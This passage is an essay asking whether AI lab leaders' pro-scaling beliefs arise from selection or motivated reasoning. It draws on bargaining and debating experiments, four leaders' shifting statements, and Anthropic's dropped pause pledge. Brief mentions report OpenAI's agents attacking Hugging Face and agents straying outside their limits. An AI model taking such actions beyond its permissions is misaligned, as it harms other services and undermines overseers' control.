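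If that is right, we should trust some of an AI leader's opinions more than others. Someone who studied the arguments about AI before thinking of running a lab is like the bargainers who read first, so their original view may be fairly sound. Their judgments about each new model's test results may be less reliable, because they read those results as the head of a company that wants to sell the model.

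The 1995 result now looks weaker. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers. Knowing one's role early again made settlement less likely, but the effect was so much smaller that their Bayesian analysis favoured a model with no effect. They still called the replication a success, partly because biased weighing of the legal arguments accounted for all of the effect they found.

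Some evidence also comes from real negotiations. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study that surveyed negotiators for teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania about which other districts they considered comparable to their own. Negotiations were more likely to fail when these judgements were self-serving. As Autor notes, though, this was not an experiment, and the negotiators may have answered strategically. AI leaders also choose what to compare themselves with, and a lab that looks careful compared with its rivals can look reckless compared with a firm of bridge engineers.

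Competitive debating provides a cleaner test outside the laboratory, because debaters argue whichever side the organisers randomly give them. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, covering 19 motions. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before they spoke, the researchers asked them three things:

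- how likely a factual claim was to be true, when its truth would help one side
- how likely the side supporting the motion was to win most of the other debates on it, which measures confidence in the case rather than in oneself
- how to divide some money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

Debaters found facts that helped their side more believable and thought their own side's case was stronger. On both measures, the gap between the sides was about a quarter of a standard deviation. If answers follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen supporter of the motion would give an answer more favourable to it than a randomly chosen opponent about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no gap. The charity question produced only weak evidence of an effect.

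An hour of listening to the other side did not noticeably narrow the gap, and the researchers found no clear evidence that offering a prize of €50 for accuracy instead of €5 reduced it. But the effect was only about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest this may be because laboratory researchers pick unusually polarising issues, or because journals prefer to publish large effects.

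A lab's leader has argued one side for years, to investors, recruits and legislators, so the effect on their beliefs could be much larger. It would probably have to be much larger to explain the gap between lab leaders and their fiercest critics. If the two groups were two standard deviations apart, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation would explain only an eighth of the gap.

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that inventors have often talked themselves into risks that could kill them too. Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol, insisted that it was safe and gave himself lead poisoning. He can't have just been lying to protect his income, since he was willing to handle it himself.

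### Where the predictions differ

Both explanations predict that most lab leaders will believe in building AI. They differ on how the belief got there.

| Question | If selection produced the pattern | If motive changed leaders' minds |
|---|---|---|
| When did the belief appear? | Before the person had a stake in AI | After they had a stake, or while they were trying to get one |
| How does the group's average move? | Mostly through people joining and leaving | Mostly through people who stay |
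| What happens after a funding round? | Founders think what they thought before | Funded founders grow more confident than similar founders who failed to raise money |
| What do successors believe? | They already agree when they take the job | They start closer to outsiders' views and drift |

New evidence, as well as motivated reasoning, can change the mind of a leader who stays. Comparing funded founders with those who failed to raise money can help separate the two causes, since both groups see much the same evidence. If both become more optimistic by the same amount, new evidence is probably the cause, but motivated reasoning becomes a more likely explanation if only the funded founders become more optimistic.

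An invented example shows how to separate turnover from changes of mind. Suppose ten lab leaders rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly they agree that their company is right to build more capable AI. Seven stay, and their ratings rise from 6 to 6.5. The other three, who all gave a 3, leave, and three people who give a 7 replace them. The mean rises by 1.55 points, from 5.1 to 6.65. Turnover contributes 3 × 4 / 10 = 1.2 points and changes of mind contribute 7 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.35 points. The Price equation would divide the rise in much the same way.

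These figures could overstate the role of selection, which looks more than three times as important as persuasion. If the newcomers were at 5 two years earlier and talked themselves up to 7 while hoping for the job, then 0.6 of the 1.2 points also came from people changing their minds. A survey of only sitting leaders would miss this, so researchers would need to survey likely candidates years before any of them became a leader.

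The AI industry has had little turnover among its most prominent leaders. Altman, Amodei, Musk and Hassabis all still run labs they helped found. Selection may explain the views these four started with, but it can't explain any later change in their average view, because nobody has joined or left the group.

The lack of turnover also means nobody can yet test what successors believe. The nearest case is Emmett Shear, who wanted AI development to slow down and ran OpenAI for about three days.

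### What four leaders said before and after

The table gives statements from before and after each leader's company took large amounts of outside money. OpenAI received its first billion dollars from Microsoft in 2019. Anthropic began raising money in 2021 and xAI in 2023. Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in January 2014, and Google has been its only funder since.

| Leader | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
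| Altman | May 2015: nobody can stop AI, so someone other than Google should build it first. June 2015: AI will most likely end the world, but there will be great companies in the meantime | May 2023: signs a statement on the risk of extinction. November 2023: doesn't think everyone will go extinct. September 2026: agrees that the frontier needs pacing |
| Amodei | 2016: co-writes a paper on how AI systems could cause accidents | October 2023: puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. September 2025: puts it at 25 per cent. September 2026: calls for pacing |
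| Musk | August 2014: AI may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. March 2023: signs a call for a six-month pause | June 2025: would rather take part than watch. September 2026: "Dario is right" |
| Hassabis | 2012: warns Musk that AI could be dangerous, according to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk | May 2023: signs the statement on extinction. September 2026: supports pacing |

Altman made his statement about Google in a private email to Musk before OpenAI existed, so it is good evidence that he already held the belief about rivals. The email became public through their lawsuit. *If Anyone Builds It* finds it suspicious that researchers at AI companies now justify their work by saying that China would otherwise get there first, because that isn't what they said when OpenAI began. The email partly answers this, since Altman was already making the same argument about Google. But it doesn't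 show that he reached the belief without any motive, because he was proposing an AI project in the same message.

His statements about extinction changed much more. Selection can't explain this, because he was the same person throughout. He might have learned something reassuring from OpenAI's models. But according to Obsolete, it would be a grave mistake to conclude that anyone could control a superintelligence because ChatGPT mostly does what users ask. And Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who could see the same models and had no lab to finance, became more alarmed in 2023. This contrast is only weak evidence for motivated reasoning, since these two may not be typical of researchers outside the labs.

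What Altman did next is also hard to explain by motive. If he adjusted his views to suit investors, he should have sounded most relaxed when he needed money most. Instead he endorsed pacing in September 2026, the same month Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion. One could answer that a slowdown by everybody would have barely harmed OpenAI, or that he wanted to seem responsible after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Both answers are plausible, but if we accept enough answers like these, motive could explain any statement.

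Amodei's record fits selection best. His estimate of the danger did not fall between 2023 and 2025, even though Anthropic raised well over $10 billion in that time. He did change his mind about whose money to take. In July 2025, WIRED reported that he had told staff in a message that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf states, which it had been reluctant to do. He admitted that this would enrich dictators and said that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that capital. He evidently knew that the need for money was driving the decision, so it wasn't motivated reasoning in the usual sense.

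Musk says he changed his mind, but xAI's funding can't have been the cause. He set up the company in March 2023, the same month he signed the call for a pause, and its first multi-billion-dollar round came more than a year later. Wanting to take part, or not wanting Altman to win, may have been enough to change his mind.

Hassabis has been fairly consistent about the dangers of AI, and his clearest shift has been on weapons. When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google, they reportedly made Google agree that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. Google had a commercial interest in defence contracts by then, but the world had also become more dangerous, as the announcement said.

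Four people are too few to settle much. Even if money had no effect and each leader were equally likely to become more or less optimistic, all four would become more optimistic one time in 16, or about 6 per cent of the time. That is slightly above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The four also talk to one another and respond to the same events, so they are not fully independent cases. And public statements depend on the audience, as Altman's two statements in 2023 suggest.

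### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Anthropic's change of policy is a clearer case than most of these statements because the company put both its old and new positions in writing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Semafor reported that a new version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

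All seven founders were at Anthropic in both 2023 and 2026, so leadership turnover can't explain the change. Investors' money is an obvious possible explanation, but large investors had been willing to accept the old promise, perhaps because they never expected Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round on 12 February, in the same month as the change but while the old promise was still in force. Amazon had announced an investment of up to $4 billion within a week of the original promise.

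The founders could also have changed their minds honestly. In 2023 they could hope that rivals would make similar promises and that governments would turn them into law. By 2026 several rivals were close behind and the United States had passed no such law, so a pause by Anthropic alone would have hurt the company more and achieved less. A leader who only wanted the company to keep growing would have found this argument just as convincing.

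The exceptions Anthropic allowed for in advance offer one way to judge between the two. In the 2023 version, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. It did not list ordinary commercial competition, which was already foreseeable. This counts somewhat in favour of motive, because people deserve some suspicion when they find a new exception just as a rule becomes hard to keep.

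A third possibility is that nobody's beliefs changed. The founders may have thought all along that slowing down alone was pointless. If so, the original promise didn't match their views, and the revision corrected that. But nine months later Anthropic chose to delay its next model unilaterally, so they can't have thought it entirely pointless.

### When both happen at once

Selection and self-persuasion can reinforce each other, because some people persuade themselves more easily than others. If investors and boards prefer people who persuade themselves easily, they select for that tendency as well as for the belief.

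The experiments offer some support for this. Schwardmann and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side. Investors watching a pitch may respond the same way. Stark and Milyavsky gave 468 law students a questionnaire about how much they prefer clear answers to ambiguity, and then the accident case. Students with a strong preference were more biased towards their own client. Such people also tend to be decisive, which boards presumably like in a chief executive.

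Suppose 20 of 100 would-be founders persuade themselves easily. After months of pitching, 80 per cent of these 20 believe their own pitch, as do 20 per cent of the other 80. If investors fund half of the believers and 30 per cent of the rest in each of three rounds, the easily persuaded will make up about 36 per cent of the founders who remain.

These founders might pass a test for sincerity and still be bad judges of risk. They would hold whatever belief their work in the last few years had required, and would probably adopt another if the company needed it. The selection explanation assumes that beliefs persist, so it would fit these founders poorly even though selection had put them in their positions. But the debating study also contains evidence against this account. More experienced and more successful debaters were less biased than others about the facts, although they were just as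 biased in their confidence that their side would win.

Candidates may also adopt the views that funders want before meeting any funders. A researcher who hopes to start a lab will notice which founders raise money, and may come to find their arguments persuasive. Her belief would predate the funding, so it would look like selection in the table of predictions, even though the prospect of money caused it. The relevant date is when she first hoped for the money, which is much harder to establish than the date of a funding round.

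*If Anyone Builds It* also combines selection and motivated reasoning when it claims that lab founders had convinced themselves all would be well. Yudkowsky and Soares say they spoke to many of these people beforehand, and that nearly all had seen the arguments that superintelligence would be lethal. This is rare evidence of what leaders thought before they had a stake. But it comes from two committed opponents recalling private conversations, and people who reject an argument have not necessarily deceived themselves.

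### Whether beliefs matter at all

Explanations based on selection and on motivated reasoning both assume that leaders' beliefs affect what labs do. A dispute between two Marxists about the state gives a reason to doubt this. In *The State in Capitalist Society* (1969), Ralph Miliband argued that Western governments serve business, partly because senior officials come from the same families and schools as business leaders and share their outlook. Nicos Poulantzas replied in *New Left Review* that the state serves capital because of its place in the economic system, and would do so whoever its officials were. He saw the officials' backgrounds as an effect of this role, not its cause. He likewise criticized Miliband's treatment of company managers, whose motives he thought much less important than their position in production.

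On a view like Poulantzas's, the job of running a frontier lab forces whoever holds it to scale. If a critic of AI replaced Amodei at Anthropic now, she would inherit tens of billions of dollars in computing bills due within a year. She would need revenue to pay them, and to earn it she would need models that customers prefer to a rival's. The behaviour of current leaders partly supports this view. Zuckerberg, Musk and Amodei disagree about how dangerous AI is, but all three have kept training more capable models.

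Miliband answered that Poulantzas had gone too far. If the system determines everything, it should make no difference whether democrats or fascists run the state, and it plainly does. The same objection applies to AI. Anthropic held back its Mythos model for months and later delayed another, and it is hard to believe every possible chief executive would have done both. A leader in that job probably can't stop altogether but has some freedom over how fast to go, and within that range their beliefs still matter.

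Having to defend a view can also lead people to believe it. A leader whose job requires her to defend growth every week does for years what the debaters did for 15 minutes. She may come to sincerely believe her own arguments. Leaders who can't will find the job harder to bear and may leave.

### Different causes, different remedies

If motive distorts leaders' judgement, the natural remedy is to improve that judgement, but simply warning people about bias doesn't seem to work. When Babcock and colleagues told bargainers about self-serving bias, the warning had no effect. The bargainers expected their opponents to be biased but thought themselves immune.

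Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case did work. In an experiment with 98 MBA students, one of the 23 pairs who did this exercise failed to settle, compared with nine of the 26 pairs who did not. The gap between the two sides' guesses about the judge's award was $4,676 with the exercise and $21,783 without it. Stark and Milyavsky also found that the exercise made law students' predictions less biased, but it did not remove their bias about what was fair. Other researchers tried it with practising lawyers in real cases and could not reproduce the benefit, perhaps because the lawyers cared more about winning.

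AI leaders have far more invested in the outcome than any of these lawyers. Anthropic has in a sense already done the exercise in the 93 pages of risks in its prospectus, though it had a legal reason to do so and its bankers were waiting to sell the shares. Letting people without a stake make some of the judgements would probably help more, and Amodei and Altman have promised to do this with outside evaluators. But a lab that chooses and pays its own evaluators can select those who agree with it.

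If selection is the main reason AI leaders hold growth-compatible beliefs, training them to reason better would change little, since they may be reasoning well already. One would have to change who funds and controls the labs. Governments or charities might fund founders with different beliefs, and directors with no shares might appoint different successors. These selectors would have their own preferences. A defence ministry, for example, might favour founders who think a foreign rival is about to win. New shareholders can also do little about founders who already hold most of the votes.

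Replacing leaders would work badly if their beliefs came from self-persuasion. A sceptic put in charge of a lab would have to argue for its growth, and might well believe in it after a year or two. She would need a job that didn't reward her for believing, with pay that didn't depend on growth and a board that would support her if she decided to stop. If competition forces every lab to scale whatever its leader thinks, even that would not be enough, and only rules that bind all the labs would help.

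Shared rules can work without changing anyone's motives or replacing anybody. If Anyone Builds It describes how anaesthetists grew used to losing between one and ten patients in every 10,000, a rate that barely changed for more than two decades. In the 1980s they adopted simple monitoring standards, and deaths fell about a hundredfold. Anaesthetists had many deaths to learn from, but labs can write similar standards for smaller failures, such as agents that stray outside their limits, and check whether these become rarer.
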